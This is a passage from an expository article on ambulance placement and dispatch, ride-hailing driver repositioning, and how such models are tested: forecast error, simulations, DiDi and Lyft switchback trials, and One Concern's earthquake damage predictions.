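In the example so far, the placement with the highest total also puts an ambulance in each district. Suppose instead that B is a remote valley that has one expected call a day, while A still has 10 and *q* is still 0.4. An ambulance in B covers 0.6 calls a day, whereas a third ambulance in A covers 0.96. Putting all three in A covers 9.36 of the 11 expected calls, while putting two in A and one in B covers 9.0.

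The case for putting all three ambulances in A is that every emergency counts the same wherever it happens. Keeping one in the valley means that about 130 more callers a year wait too long. Living in a city makes those people no less ill, and a planner who overlooks them because nobody can name them in advance still makes them worse off. Felder and Brinkmann (2002), in *Spatial allocation of emergency medical services*, frame the choice as one between the lowest death rate and equal access. If delays are equally deadly in both places, more people die under equal access.

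The argument for keeping the valley's ambulance there compares what each group stands to lose. Moving it to A raises A's coverage from 84% to 94% and cuts the valley's from 60% to zero. The valley's residents also help pay for the service, yet the loss falls on them every day. *Enhancing Accessibility of Rural Populations through Vehicle-based Services* (2024) contrasts the utilitarian approach, which puts a service closest to the most people, with the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which gives the greatest benefit to the worst off.

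Censored demand strengthens the case for placing an ambulance in the valley. If the valley has two emergencies a day but only one is recorded, an ambulance there covers 1.2 calls a day instead of 0.6, which justifies placing it there even if the goal is to maximise total coverage. A planner who maximises the number of recorded calls covered will therefore tend to underserve places that under-report. A guarantee of coverage for each area does not depend on how many calls are recorded.

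Fairness measures also give poor results if planners use them alone. *Fairness and Efficiency* notes that maximising coverage favours city centres over suburbs, and it considers two fairness measures. The Rawlsian criterion maximises coverage in the worst-covered area. In the valley example, it rates two ambulances in A and one in B the same as one in A and two in B, because the worst-covered area has 60% coverage either way, although the first placement covers 9.0 calls and the second 6.84. The Gini coefficient measures how unequal coverage is. With one ambulance in each district, both have 60% coverage and the Gini coefficient is zero. Adding a third in A improves A's coverage without reducing B's, but it increases inequality, so a planner who minimised the Gini coefficient would leave the third ambulance unused.

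A common solution is to maximise total coverage while requiring every area to reach some minimum. In the valley example, a minimum of 60% reduces coverage by 0.36 calls a day. This seems more defensible than either extreme because a health authority can see how much the guarantee reduces coverage and defend the figure in public. The authority still has to decide what to guarantee. *Equity in Stochastic Healthcare Facility Location* (2021) describes work by Chanta and colleagues that tried three rural fairness objectives alongside expected coverage: the longest distance from an uncovered zone to a station, the number of uncovered zones, and the number of uncovered rural zones. The two counts give each zone they include the same weight, whether it contains a hamlet or a town.

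Many standards are already compromises. Norway's targets are 12 minutes in urban areas and 25 in rural ones, according to *Improving ambulance coverage in a mixed urban-rural region in Norway* by van den Berg, Fiskerstrand and colleagues. The double standard model, which Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe, requires everyone to have a station within a set distance, and a set share of demand to have one within a shorter distance. It then puts spare capacity where calls are frequent by maximising the demand that has two stations within the shorter distance.

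Planners can also rotate ambulances between placements. Jagtenberg and Mason, in *Improving fairness in ambulance planning by time sharing*, observe that several placements may come close to the highest total coverage while covering different regions, so the choice of who gets coverage may be arbitrary. They propose dividing time between good placements and judging the result by the Bernoulli–Nash measure, which multiplies coverage levels together, so the score is zero if anyone is never covered. In the valley example, if the measure counts each expected call once, the score is highest when the third ambulance spends about 89% of its time in the valley. *Fairness over time in dynamic resource allocation with an application in Healthcare* (2021) similarly aims to avoid always putting the same people at a disadvantage. Rotation works less well if the valley's residents need to know whether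 they are covered on a given night.

### Sending the nearest ambulance can leave a gap

A placement lasts only until the next call. Suppose all three ambulances in the original example are free, with two in A and one in B, and someone calls from near the boundary. The ambulance in B is 4 minutes away and the nearest one in A is 6, both within the limit. If the dispatcher sends the one from B, the two left in A have an expected coverage of 8.4 calls. If the dispatcher sends one from A, each district still has an ambulance and expected coverage is 9.0 calls.

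*Operation of an ambulance fleet under uncertainty* (2022) describes a dispatch rule by Jagtenberg and colleagues that makes this calculation for every call. Among the ambulances that can arrive in time, it picks the one whose absence leaves the highest expected coverage. The rule did better in their simulation than sending the closest ambulance, but the simulation assumed that every job took the same time wherever the patient was.

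When no free ambulance can reach a caller in time, the rule still picks the one whose absence reduces coverage least, however far away it is. A patient could wait 30 minutes when another ambulance was 16 minutes away, because both responses miss a 15-minute limit and the score treats them as equally bad. The problem comes from measuring coverage as pass or fail, not from looking ahead. Researchers can avoid it by scoring placements on patients' chances of survival, which fall gradually as the wait grows.

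Other rules limit how much longer one caller waits so that an ambulance is available for the next. *New Heuristics for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (2024) describes two. One protects the least-prepared zone, but only for priority 2 and 3 emergencies. The other divides preparedness by travel time, so that a long drive counts against an ambulance.

Decision-theoretic dispatch goes further by putting a value on the whole situation that each choice leaves behind:

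*V*(*s*) = min over *a* of [ *c*(*s*, *a*) + γ E *V*(*s*′) ]

Here *s* is the current situation, including waiting calls, traffic and the position of every vehicle. *a* is the vehicle to send, *c* is this caller's wait, and *s*′ is the situation at the next decision. E is the average over what might happen in between, γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later waits less weight, and *V* is the total expected waiting time from that point on.

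In the boundary example, suppose there is a 30% chance that someone in B calls before B's ambulance returns, and that help from A would take 10 minutes longer to reach them. If B's ambulance would reach the first caller in 4 minutes, sending it adds an expected delay of 3 minutes for a later caller, for a total of 7. If one of A's ambulances would take 6 minutes and add an expected later delay of half a minute, the total is 6.5, so sending it is better. With a 10% chance of a call in B, the total for B's ambulance falls to 5 minutes, and sending it, the nearest, is better. The two totals are equal at 25%, so a forecast that overstates the risk in B can make the first caller wait two extra minutes needlessly.

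*V* is hard to find when there are too many situations to list. Reinforcement learning estimates it by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Suppose the program's estimate for a situation is 40 minutes of future waiting. It tries a dispatch that adds 6 minutes of waiting and leads to a situation with an estimate of 38, which suggests the first estimate should have been 44. With a learning rate of 0.1, the program raises that estimate a tenth of the way to 44, giving 40.4. It repeats this process across many simulated days.

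Mukhopadhyay, Pettet and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Decision-Theoretic Pipeline for Responder Dispatch*, object that training such a policy for a whole city can take weeks, and that earlier methods would have to start again if an ambulance broke down or traffic changed. Their program works only from the current situation. For the vehicles it could send, it simulates possible sequences of later incidents and looks for the choice with the lowest expected cost. They report shorter response times and far less computing than existing methods. Nashville's system at the time sent the vehicle closest in a straight line, ignoring roads. The city's records showed that this could draw vehicles away from their stations and lengthen later responses near those stations.

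A better forecast would not remove the moral objection to passing over the nearest vehicle, because the person on the phone is in danger now, while a call from B may never come. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe an approach that avoids this conflict by always sending the nearest vehicle and moving the others between calls. This also means that nobody waits for help while the system runs calculations. They note that services rarely adopt methods that plan after an incident has occurred.

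Repositioning brings back the conflict between total coverage and guarantees. If two of the three ambulances are out and the last is in B, moving it to A raises expected coverage from 3 calls to 6 but leaves B without an ambulance. A service that maximises total coverage would always make this move, so any guarantee for B has to apply to repositioning as well as to the original plan.

Central planning also needs working communications, which an explosion in Nashville disrupted for four days in 2020. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues suggest that in such cases each vehicle could plan for itself using local information, though this would reduce coordination.

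### Choosing moves for idle drivers

A ride-hailing platform faces a similar problem with far more vehicles. Yang and Ramezani, in *A Learning Method for Real-time Repositioning in E-hailing Services*, divide the city into hexagons and let each idle car stay where it is, move to a neighbouring hexagon, or go to one of the few hexagons with the most unserved requests. Without the last option, a car on the outskirts would need a series of short moves to reach a busy area.

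They then estimate what each move is worth. The chance that a car gets a request in a hexagon is

*p* = 1 − e^(−θ × requests / idle cars)

where θ controls how quickly the chance rises as requests outnumber cars. If θ is 1 and a hexagon has 20 unserved requests and 10 idle cars, each car has an 86% chance. A match after a long drive earns less credit than a match after a short one. The estimate also includes where trips from that hexagon tend to end and how good the prospects are there, so a busy hexagon is worth less if its riders mostly travel to places with no return fares. The program sets all values to zero at the end of the day and works backwards, one time step at a time.

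The best move for each driver alone may be a bad plan for the fleet. Suppose a stadium and a station each need one more car. After the cost of the drive, driver 1 can expect to earn $12 at the stadium or $10 at the station, and driver 2 can expect $11 or $4. Both prefer the stadium. A platform that assigns them jointly solves

max Σ *g*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ

where *g*ᵢⱼ is driver *i*'s expected gain from going to place *j*, and *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the platform sends him there and 0 if not. Each driver gets at most one destination, and each place gets no more drivers than it needs. The best plan sends driver 2 to the stadium and driver 1 to the station, for a total of $21 instead of $16. Driver 1 gives up $2 to make that possible, and a self-employed driver may not agree to it.

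Yang and Ramezani's joint assignment is designed to reduce the time that unmatched riders spend waiting, with priority for the most urgent requests. Unassigned cars follow the values calculated for a single driver. In a simulation of Manhattan, the combination did better than either part alone, and better than parking or driving at random. This is weaker evidence than field tests like those at DiDi and Lyft, because the simulated drivers always obeyed. The unassigned cars might also crowd together, since each follows values calculated as if no other car were choosing where to go.

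### When every driver sees the same map

A platform that cannot assign drivers often shows them a map of forecast demand instead. Suppose 30 idle drivers see an accurate forecast of 20 requests downtown and 10 at the harbour, with five cars already waiting in each place. Downtown looks better, so all 30 go there. Downtown then has 35 cars for 20 requests, and 15 drivers earn nothing. The harbour has five cars for 10 requests, and five riders go without. Sending 15 drivers downtown and five to the harbour would have served everyone and let the other 10 stay where they were.

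The forecast of requests was correct, but each driver's earnings also depended on where the others went. Showing drivers the number of requests per car instead does not fully solve this, because the ratio reflects where the cars are before anybody moves. At that point, downtown has four requests per car and the harbour two, so everyone still picks downtown.

Beojone and Geroliminis, in *Providing a Revenue-forecasting Scheme to Relocate Groups of Ride-Sourcing Drivers*, simulated this in central Shenzhen with fleets of 2,000 to 3,000 cars. More riders gave up when all drivers went to the region with the most demand per driver than when drivers did not reposition. The researchers then gave some drivers individual earnings forecasts that took account of their location and the demand other drivers were already covering. When a quarter of a 2,000-car fleet received these forecasts, the average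 guided driver out-earned 97% of unguided drivers, partly because guided drivers had information that others lacked. The number of riders giving up rose slightly once more than half the fleet received forecasts, and average earnings across the fleet dipped once more than three-quarters did.

Haferkamp and colleagues designed a map that changes with each driver's position and with other drivers' choices. The score for each waiting place is

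*x* = *c* − *b* − *t*

where *c* is the number of cancellations expected nearby, *b* is the number of idle drivers already there or on their way, and *t* is the driving time. Each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Take a northern place with *c* = 1, *b* = 0.2 and *t* = 0.9 for one driver, and a closer place with 0.6, 0 and 0.2. The northern place scores −0.1 and the closer one 0.4. For a driver already in the north, *t* might be 0.1 and the northern place would score 0.7. When a driver picks a destination, *b* rises there, and the next driver to open the map sees a lower score.

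The map uses cancellations instead of demand because a busy area may already get enough cars from drivers dropping off passengers. But cancellations depend on where the map sends drivers. The researchers therefore simulated 20 days with one version of the map, recorded where riders cancelled, used those records to build the next version, and repeated this 20 times. In Manhattan, the cancellation rate settled after about five rounds.

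They tested the map in simulations with 200 drivers and about 6,400 requests. When every driver followed it, riders in Manhattan cancelled 2.2% of requests, compared with about 7% under a map that showed only expected demand. Leaving out the count of other idle drivers raised the rate from 2.2% to 3.0% in Manhattan and from 5.7% to about 7.5% in Brooklyn, which is a fairly direct measure of the effect of crowding. When drivers departed moderately from the demand-only map, cancellations in Manhattan fell from 7.0% to about 5.5%, presumably because the drivers spread out.

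The two simulations gave different results on whether a shared demand map is worse than none. In Shenzhen it was worse than leaving drivers where they were, but in Manhattan it was much better than sending each driver to the nearest waiting place, which led to a 12.3% cancellation rate. The Shenzhen map had three large regions, while the Manhattan map had 100 waiting places. A coarse map probably causes more crowding because it gives drivers fewer places to choose from. Individual guidance did better than a shared map in both simulations, but Haferkamp and colleagues' version relies on drivers reporting where they are going, and its advantage shrinks as more of them ignore the advice.

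Individual maps can still leave some riders worse off. Compared with sending drivers to the nearest waiting place, Haferkamp and colleagues' map slightly reduced service in the outermost corners of both boroughs, where few people request rides. The map was designed to minimise total cancellations, and the gains near the centre were larger than the losses in the corners. A platform that wanted to protect riders in the corners would have to set a minimum level of service there, as an ambulance service can for a remote valley.

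## Testing models on everyday ambulance calls and rides

Ambulance services and ride-hailing companies can test a model on thousands of ordinary days before they rely on it. The simplest test compares the model's forecasts with what happened. Analysts can then replay past days, simulate a whole city, and finally change what real vehicles do. Each step takes more resources but measures more directly whether the model gets people help or a ride sooner.

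### Forecast error, calibration and backtests

Analysts often measure forecast error with the root-mean-square error:

RMSE = √( (1/*n*) Σ (forecast − actual)² )

Root mean squared error (RMSE) squares each error, so one large miss counts for more than several small ones. If a model expects 10 calls in one district and 5 in another, and the districts get 10 and 12, the errors are 0 and 7 and the RMSE is 4.95. RMSE works well for comparing two models on the same data. Comparing it across different cities or cell sizes means little, because busier cells produce larger errors. It also doesn't show where the errors fall, so a model's overall score can improve because of better predictions downtown while its predictions for the suburbs get worse.

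A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often events happen. To test this, an analyst collects all the hours for which the model predicted a 30% chance of a call and checks whether about 30% of them had a call. This can catch errors that don't show up in the average. In the earlier example of a district with icy evenings, the simple Poisson model had the right average but badly underestimated the chance of three or more calls.

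A calibrated model can still be useless. In the same district, at least one call comes in on 26% of evenings. A model that predicts 26% every evening is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the same forecast for an icy evening, when the chance of a call is 96%, as for an ordinary one, when it is 18%.

The effect of poor calibration depends on the decision. If a model predicts twice as many calls as it should in every district, the expected-coverage formula still gives the same ambulance placement, because every option's score doubles and the ranking doesn't change. But a city that uses those predictions to decide how many ambulances to buy could buy more than it needs. If the model doubles the figure only for the city centre, the placement can also be wrong.

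Analysts need to run all these checks as a backtest, on data the model has not seen. The safest way is to train on earlier months and test on later ones. If they pick test hours at random, 6 p.m. during a storm can end up in the training data and 7 p.m. during the same storm in the test data, which makes the model look better than it would on a new storm.

Even a careful backtest uses records that reflect where the vehicles actually were. If a model would have stationed an ambulance in a remote valley, the records can't show how quickly it would have arrived. The test data also omit censored demand, so a model can score very well while ignoring districts where demand goes unrecorded.

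### When a bad forecast does little harm

The two-district ambulance example shows why forecast error is a poor measure of harm. Given a forecast of 10 calls in A and 5 in B, the planner put two ambulances in A and one in B. If B then gets 12 calls, the forecast for B was less than half the actual number, and any error measure would score it poorly.

With the actual calls and the same busy probability of 0.4, the planned placement covers 8.4 calls in A and 7.2 in B, or 15.6 in all. The best placement would have been one ambulance in A and two in B, which covers 6 + 10.08 = 16.08. The decision loss is

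16.08 − 15.6 = 0.48 calls, or 3%

The loss is small because a perfect forecast would have moved only one ambulance, and that ambulance was nearly as useful in A. Extra calls would also keep the ambulances busier, but if the busy probability rises in proportion to the calls, to about 0.59, the loss is still only 4%. B's residents suffer from the surge mostly because the city has three ambulances for 22 calls.

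A much smaller error can reduce coverage more. Suppose the original forecast of 10 and 5 calls is correct, and there is also a station on the boundary. The planner's software estimates that an ambulance there can reach all of A easily and all of B in 14 minutes, just inside a 15-minute limit. Putting all three ambulances at the boundary would then cover 14.04 of the 15 calls, well above the 11.4 for the two-and-one split, so the planner moves them there. But the drive to B actually takes 16 minutes, so B has no coverage, and the plan covers 9.36 calls instead of the split's 11.4.

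The travel-time estimate was off by an eighth, and the decision loss was 18%. Errors matter most near a cutoff, where they change whether a whole district counts as covered. Part of this loss comes from the pass-or-fail score, which counts patients in B as uncovered even though they wait only one minute past the limit.

This is also how Pettet and colleagues' crash forecasts could score worse on standard measures and still produce shorter response times. An emergency service choosing between two models should run both through its own placement rule and compare the results as well as the models' errors.

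### Simulated fleets with perfect and naive forecasts

Measuring decision loss for a whole fleet usually requires a simulator, because moving one car changes which car is free for the next request. Simulation is also safer than a live trial. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *A multi-functional simulation platform for on-demand ride service operations* that a company testing an immature algorithm on real customers risks long detours, idle cars and riders who never come back. They also note that some earlier ride-hailing simulators had cars jump between squares on a grid instead of driving along roads, and many ignored when riders lose patience or drivers log off. Researchers typically tested their algorithms on private simulators, which makes their claims hard to compare.

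Pouls, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) used simulation in *Adaptive forecast-driven repositioning for dynamic ride-sharing* to test how much a better forecast helps. They modelled a service in which passengers with different destinations can share a car. The requests came from taxi records in Hamburg and New York and from DiDi's records in Chengdu. They also ran Manhattan separately, and simulated a Wednesday and a Sunday for each area.

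Their benchmark was a reactive method that, whenever the service has to reject a request, sends the nearest idle car there in the hope that more requests will follow. The researchers chose fleets large enough for the service to accept roughly 90–95% of requests with this method. They compared it with a program that looks an hour ahead and moves idle cars every 30 seconds to cover as many expected requests as possible without too much driving.

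The program ran with two forecasts. The perfect forecast used the actual number of requests about to arrive in each area. The naive forecast assumed the next hour would bring as many requests as the last one.

| Requests rejected | No repositioning | Reactive | Perfect forecast | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | 15.44% | 6.22% | 2.50% | 2.33% |
| New York City | 73.98% | 6.98% | 4.07% | 4.00% |
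| Manhattan only | 34.63% | 2.25% | 0.33% | 0.38% |
| Chengdu | 45.65% | 6.25% | 0.91% | 1.00% |
| Average | 42.42% | 5.43% | 1.95% | 1.93% |

Acting on forecasts instead of only reacting cut rejections by about 3.5 percentage points on average and shortened the average wait by about 30 seconds. But perfect knowledge of the next hour did no better on average than a naive forecast that copied the last hour, so better forecasting might not help a company serve more riders. This is surprising because the naive forecast was much less accurate than the best published model Pouls and colleagues used for comparison, with an RMSE of 35.54 against 24.10 on New York data in half-hour intervals.

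Forecast accuracy does matter at certain hours, though the averages don't show it. The naive forecast is always an hour behind, so it expects too few requests when demand rises quickly in the morning rush. In Manhattan, the program rejected 2.30% of morning requests with the naive forecast and none with the perfect one. In Hamburg, it rejected 4.71% with the naive forecast and 3.57% with the perfect one. In the evening, the naive forecast expected too many requests as demand fell. This helped in Hamburg, where the program rejected 0.52% of requests instead of 0.82%. Pouls and colleagues explain that the program tries to avoid unnecessary moves and can overestimate how many requests its cars will manage to serve, and the inflated forecast happened to correct for this.

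A naive forecast works for rides because a busy area produces plenty of requests every hour. It would be useless for ambulances, because a district that averages half a call an hour has no calls in most hours, and after each of those hours the naive forecast would be zero.

The 3.5-point gain may be somewhat overstated. The simulation assumed that every car followed the program's instructions, and taxi records leave out people who never found a taxi. The researchers also chose the look-ahead period, cell size and updating interval that worked best on the same days they used for the main results, which probably inflates the gain a little. The gain varied from 1.27 to 5.44 points depending on the city and fleet size. It was smaller with fewer cars, because when every car is busy there are none to reposition.

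### Why comparing drivers gives the wrong answer

A field experiment avoids assumptions about how people behave. But giving advice to a random half of the drivers and comparing them with the other half is unreliable. Drivers compete for the same riders, so advising one changes the results of another. This problem, called interference, doesn't arise when testing a medicine, because one patient's pill doesn't affect the next patient.

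Suppose each half of a fleet completes 100 rides an evening. The company then advises one half, and those drivers complete 105 rides while the others complete 95, because five riders who would have gone to unadvised drivers now go to advised ones. The experiment measures a difference of 10 rides between the two halves, but the city's total is still 200, and advising every driver would add no rides.

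Interference can also hide a real benefit. If the advice spreads cars more evenly, the unadvised drivers may face less competition, and both halves may complete 105 rides. The comparison then shows no difference, although the city has gained 10 rides. Lyft's engineers worried about interference when they replaced the program that matches riders with drivers. The new program would have rebalanced cars for everyone, including the people it did not match, according to *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023).

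### Switching a whole city back and forth

A switchback experiment puts everyone in the city on the same program and switches programs over time. Lyft's engineers describe a simplified version with one-hour periods. A random draw decides which program runs from midnight to 1 a.m. on Monday, and the other program runs for the next hour. The draw repeats for each following pair of hours, and in the second week every hour gets the opposite program. Over the two weeks, each program runs once in every hour of the week, so analysts won't mistake a busy Friday night for the effect of a better algorithm.

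The main weakness is carry-over. When the system switches programs, the cars are still where the old program left them. Suppose a new program would eventually add 10 rides an hour, but the gain builds up and fades gradually. Over three hours with the new program, the city gains 0, 5 and then 10 rides. In the three hours after the switch back, it still gains 10, then 5, then 0. Both programs average 5 extra rides an hour, so the new program's estimated effect is zero.

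Dropping the first two hours of each period would recover the true difference of 10 but throw away two-thirds of the data. Lyft faced a similar problem because most of its measures took two to three hours to settle after the new program came on. Its engineers concluded that they needed periods of more than four hours. The tests had to run longer because a week has only 42 four-hour periods, compared with 168 one-hour periods.

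### What DiDi and Lyft found

*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a new DiDi program that learns the value of having a free car in each part of a city. When it matches a car with a rider, it factors in both the fare and the driver's prospects at the destination. DiDi's standard program did not account for what happened after the trip. DiDi compared the two programs in a two-week switchback test in five cities, switching between them every three hours.

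| | Calls in the test | Driver income | Requests completed | Requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City I | 4.46 million | +1.977% | +0.260% | +0.087% |
| City II | 6.08 million | +1.255% | +0.680% | +0.530% |
| City IV | 1.04 million | +0.279% | +0.453% | +0.455% |
| City V | 0.47 million | −0.739% | −0.822% | −0.867% |
| City VI | 0.19 million | +0.145% | −1.102% | −0.300% |
| Average weighted by calls | | +1.342% | +0.422% | +0.296% |

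The headline gain of 1.342% in driver income mostly reflects two large cities, which supplied 86% of the calls. Weighting the five cities equally gives an average gain of under 0.6%. The researchers suspect that the old program was already good enough in small cities, where cars and requests are sparse. The city figures have no margins of error, so the drops in the smallest cities could also be due to chance. If DiDi's cities take as long to settle after a switch as Lyft's markets, the three-hour periods probably made the effect look smaller than it was, unless analysts excluded the hours after each switch.

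DiDi had also simulated two of these cities beforehand, which allows a rare comparison between simulated and real results. In City I, the simulator predicted that driver income would rise 4.28% and completed requests 3.57%. In the field test, they rose 1.977% and 0.260%. In City II, the predicted income rise of 1.36% was close to the actual 1.255%, but the simulator again overestimated the rise in completed requests, predicting 1.64% when the actual figure was 0.680%.

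Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues call the simulation fairly realistic because it got the direction right. That seems generous for City I, where it overstated the gain in completed requests about fourteenfold. However, the simulated and field results are not entirely comparable, because the field test compared a limited version of the new program with DiDi's working system, while the simulation compared the new program with a method that simply minimised the distance to pickups. Still, a simulated gain of 4% could turn out to be 1% or 2% in practice.

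DiDi later adopted the program throughout one international market. By comparing that market with others before and after the change, it estimated a 5.35% improvement in a major performance measure. This is weaker evidence than the switchback, since something else may have changed in that market at the same time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the reliably measured gains at around one percent and attributes their small size to the strength of DiDi's existing matching system.

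Lyft ran a broader test in 2021, switching programs back and forth in all its markets for about a month. The share of requests for which it could find no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of completed rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. Lyft estimated from internal models that the change was worth more than $30 million a year in revenue, and it adopted the new program everywhere.

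Lyft's 13% is a fall in the share of requests that went without a driver. Lyft doesn't give the starting share, so the figure can't be compared directly with DiDi's much smaller ones. If 4% of requests had gone without a driver, a 13% fall would bring that to about 3.5%, and matched requests would rise by only about 0.5%. The two companies' results would then be of similar size.

Both results come from the companies themselves. All the researchers on the DiDi paper worked for DiDi, and 17 of the 18 on the Lyft paper were current or former Lyft employees. The companies had much more reason to publish a success than a failure. But they had the data and the authority to switch a city from one program to another, which outside researchers rarely have.

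### Field tests of advice on where to wait

DiDi and Lyft tested matching rather than repositioning. A matching program assigns riders to drivers, so no driver has to trust a forecast and drive across town because of it. These trials show that a platform can benefit from looking beyond the current trip, but they don't show whether drivers earn more by following a heatmap.

In the most direct test, Cheng, Jha and Rajendram (2018, *Taxis strike back*) recruited 361 taxi drivers in Singapore to use an app that recommended where to look for passengers. Between September 2017 and January 2018, searches in which drivers followed the advice for at least 60% of the search took 7.33 minutes on average, compared with 9.34 minutes for other searches. Following the advice was therefore associated with a 22% saving in search time. The saving was largest, at 32%, between midnight and 6 a.m., when passengers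 were hard to find.

This figure almost certainly exaggerates the benefit, because drivers chose when to follow the advice and the researchers sorted the searches afterwards. If a driver follows the app for six minutes and finds a passenger, that counts as a six-minute search with guidance. If he finds nobody, gives up on the app and finds a passenger elsewhere six minutes later, that counts as a 12-minute search without guidance, because he followed the advice for only half of it. The app's failures therefore end up in the comparison group, which could make guided searches look shorter even if the advice were worthless.

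The evidence also comes mostly from a few drivers, since only 1.3% of the trips counted as guided and 44 drivers made 94% of those. Drivers earned S$100 for using the app for at least four hours in a month, and up to S$100 more if they followed its guidance for nearly two hours a day, so the trial can't show how many would follow it without these payments.

A later account by the project, *Driver Guidance System (DGS) for Taxi Drivers*, raises the Singapore figures to 500 drivers and a 34% saving. It also reports a test in Tokyo in April 2020, in which 29 drivers with the app spent 12% less time without a passenger than ordinary drivers. This test compared drivers, which avoids the problem of sorting searches by how they turned out. But an operator had hired the 29 specially, so they may have differed from ordinary drivers in other ways, and the test took place during a COVID lockdown.

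Neither trial measured what happened to drivers without the app, so any passengers that guided drivers took from them would count as a gain. When Cheng and colleagues simulated wider use in Singapore, the average number of trips per guided driver slowly fell as the share of taxis with the app rose from 5% to 100%. This decline would be expected if part of the early users' advantage came at other drivers' expense.

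Other estimates are lower. Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues found in a 2021 draft of *AI, Skill, and Productivity* that a demand-forecasting system shortened taxi drivers' searches for passengers by 5% on average. In the 2022 version, they report that only less skilled drivers gained, which narrowed the productivity gap between them and skilled drivers by 14%. Such a system may mainly give beginners information that experienced drivers already have.

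Information without a recommendation can help too. In 2009, Singapore's Changi Airport installed boards that showed the length of the taxi queue and flight arrival times. Agarwal, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied the installation as a natural experiment, one that researchers did not arrange. According to the Driver Guidance System project's summary, the boards cut drivers' waiting time by about 11% and raised the daily earnings of taxis that served the airport by US$3.70. Drivers with less experience of airport pickups benefited more.

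### Could an ambulance service run the same experiment?

The results for Jagtenberg and colleagues' ambulance dispatch rule and Pettet and colleagues' ambulance placements come from simulations. The gap between DiDi's simulated and real gains is a reason to be cautious about both, although ambulance crews are more likely than self-employed drivers to follow the plan.

Randomising individual calls suits some kinds of advice, as in a Copenhagen trial that alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests, because help in recognising one patient's condition has little effect on the next caller. This method doesn't suit ambulance placement, because an ambulance waiting in one area is unavailable to another, whoever calls. A service could instead alternate daily between two placement plans, switching when crews change shifts. One day's plan would have only a modest effect on the next day's results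 because most ambulances return to a station anyway. Such a trial would be hard to object to if the service didn't know which plan was better and both met its minimum guarantees.

The harder problem is getting enough calls. Suppose a new plan raises the share of calls reached in time from 90% to 91%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a service needs about 13,500 calls under each plan, even if every call is independent. A service with 100 calls a day would need about nine months, and longer in practice because calls on the same day share the same weather and traffic. DiDi's five cities handled that many ride requests in about 45 minutes.

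Before such a trial, a service could run the new model alongside its existing plan without acting on the model's recommendations. Each day the model would recommend where to place ambulances, and analysts would later count how many of that day's calls those ambulances could have reached. This would expose bad forecasts and unrealistic travel times without putting patients at risk. But because the ambulances would not have followed the model's plan, analysts would have to estimate which ones would have been busy.

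## Testing models for disasters that have not happened yet

A large ambulance service could collect enough calls in about nine months to compare two placement plans, but a city that buys an earthquake model may wait decades for a destructive earthquake. When one comes, its depth and the local soil and buildings will differ from those in the training data. Emergency managers therefore have to judge the model on disasters elsewhere, or on parts of the problem that they can check without a disaster.

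Damage records from those disasters arrive late. An outside expert told NPR in 2018 that researchers used to collect data after an earthquake and produce new models a few years later. The records also cover only the places that someone chose to inspect, and owners with cracked walls are more likely to ask for an inspection. Suppose an earthquake damages 1,000 of a town's 10,000 buildings, and inspectors visit 800 damaged buildings and 800 sound ones. Half of the records show damage, so a model fitted to them as if they were typical would predict damage to five times too many buildings in a similar town. Testing the model on the same records would not reveal the error.

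### Thousands of buildings, one earthquake

A survey of 5,000 buildings after an earthquake looks like 5,000 tests of a model. But the buildings all share one estimate of the shaking, so the model's errors tend to go together. The number of independent tests that the survey is worth is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the number of buildings and ρ is the correlation between the model's errors at any two buildings in the same earthquake. If ρ is 0.1, the 5,000 buildings are worth about 10 independent tests. Surveying 50,000 buildings would still give about 10, whereas surveying a second earthquake would give 20. If ρ is 1, the whole survey is a single test.

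### One Concern's accuracy figures

One Concern grew out of a 2014 flood in Srinagar. Its co-founder Ahmad Wani, then a Stanford engineering student, was visiting the city, and the rescue helicopters seemed to him to pick people up at random. Back at Stanford, he and other students trained a program on the public's reports of shaking in past earthquakes, then refined it with damage records from Napa. By August 2019 the company had raised $55 million in venture capital and signed contracts with Arizona, Pennsylvania and the World Bank. This account comes from The New York Times' *This High-Tech Solution to Disaster Response* (2019), which ran on the front page on 10 August as *A Tech Answer To Disaster Aid Is Falling Short*. The newspaper interviewed more than three dozen people and reviewed contracts and patents.

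Wani repeatedly described the earthquake product as 85% accurate within 15 minutes. A public-relations representative told The New York Times that it was 78% accurate across three earthquakes in California and Washington. The company's spokesman had told Route Fifty that it aimed for 75%. The first two figures measured how often the model put a block in the right damage category. Without knowing how many blocks belonged in each category, nobody outside the company could tell whether 78% was better than putting every block in the most common one. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called the figure meaningless unless the company explained its tests and showed that the model beat simple predictors such as a building's age.

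Three earthquakes are also a very small sample. Suppose each one covered 5,000 blocks. If the blocks were independent, the margin of error on 78% would be under one percentage point. With a correlation of 0.1 between blocks in the same earthquake, it is about 15 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 63% to 93%. If Napa was one of the three, the model had also already learned from some of the damage the company tested it on.

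Seattle could spot the software's mistakes without statistical analysis. The large shop missing from the map was a Costco, and T.J. McDonald of the city's emergency management office worried about what would happen if it collapsed in the middle of the day. One Concern acknowledged that the simulation missed many commercial areas because it relied largely on residential census data. McDonald's office, which engineers had designed to withstand strong earthquakes, appeared heavily damaged in the simulation. The software also counted each apartment in a high-rise as a separate building, which inflated the number destroyed.

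The company revised the product twice, adding the Costco but removing the whole University of Washington. The versions also predicted very different damage from the same simulated earthquake, so city staff had to revise nearly finished plans for sheltering displaced residents, which they had based on the first version. Without a real earthquake for comparison, staff could not tell which version was most accurate, but the predictions differed so much that at least some of the versions had to be badly wrong.

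San Francisco was an early customer and paid $148,000 for the first two years. Its emergency management director at the time, Anne Kronenberg, said the predictions would show where to send resources without first sending out structural engineers. Her successor, Mary Ellen Carroll, ended the contract because of the cost and because the city could not validate the data. Los Angeles let its contract expire.

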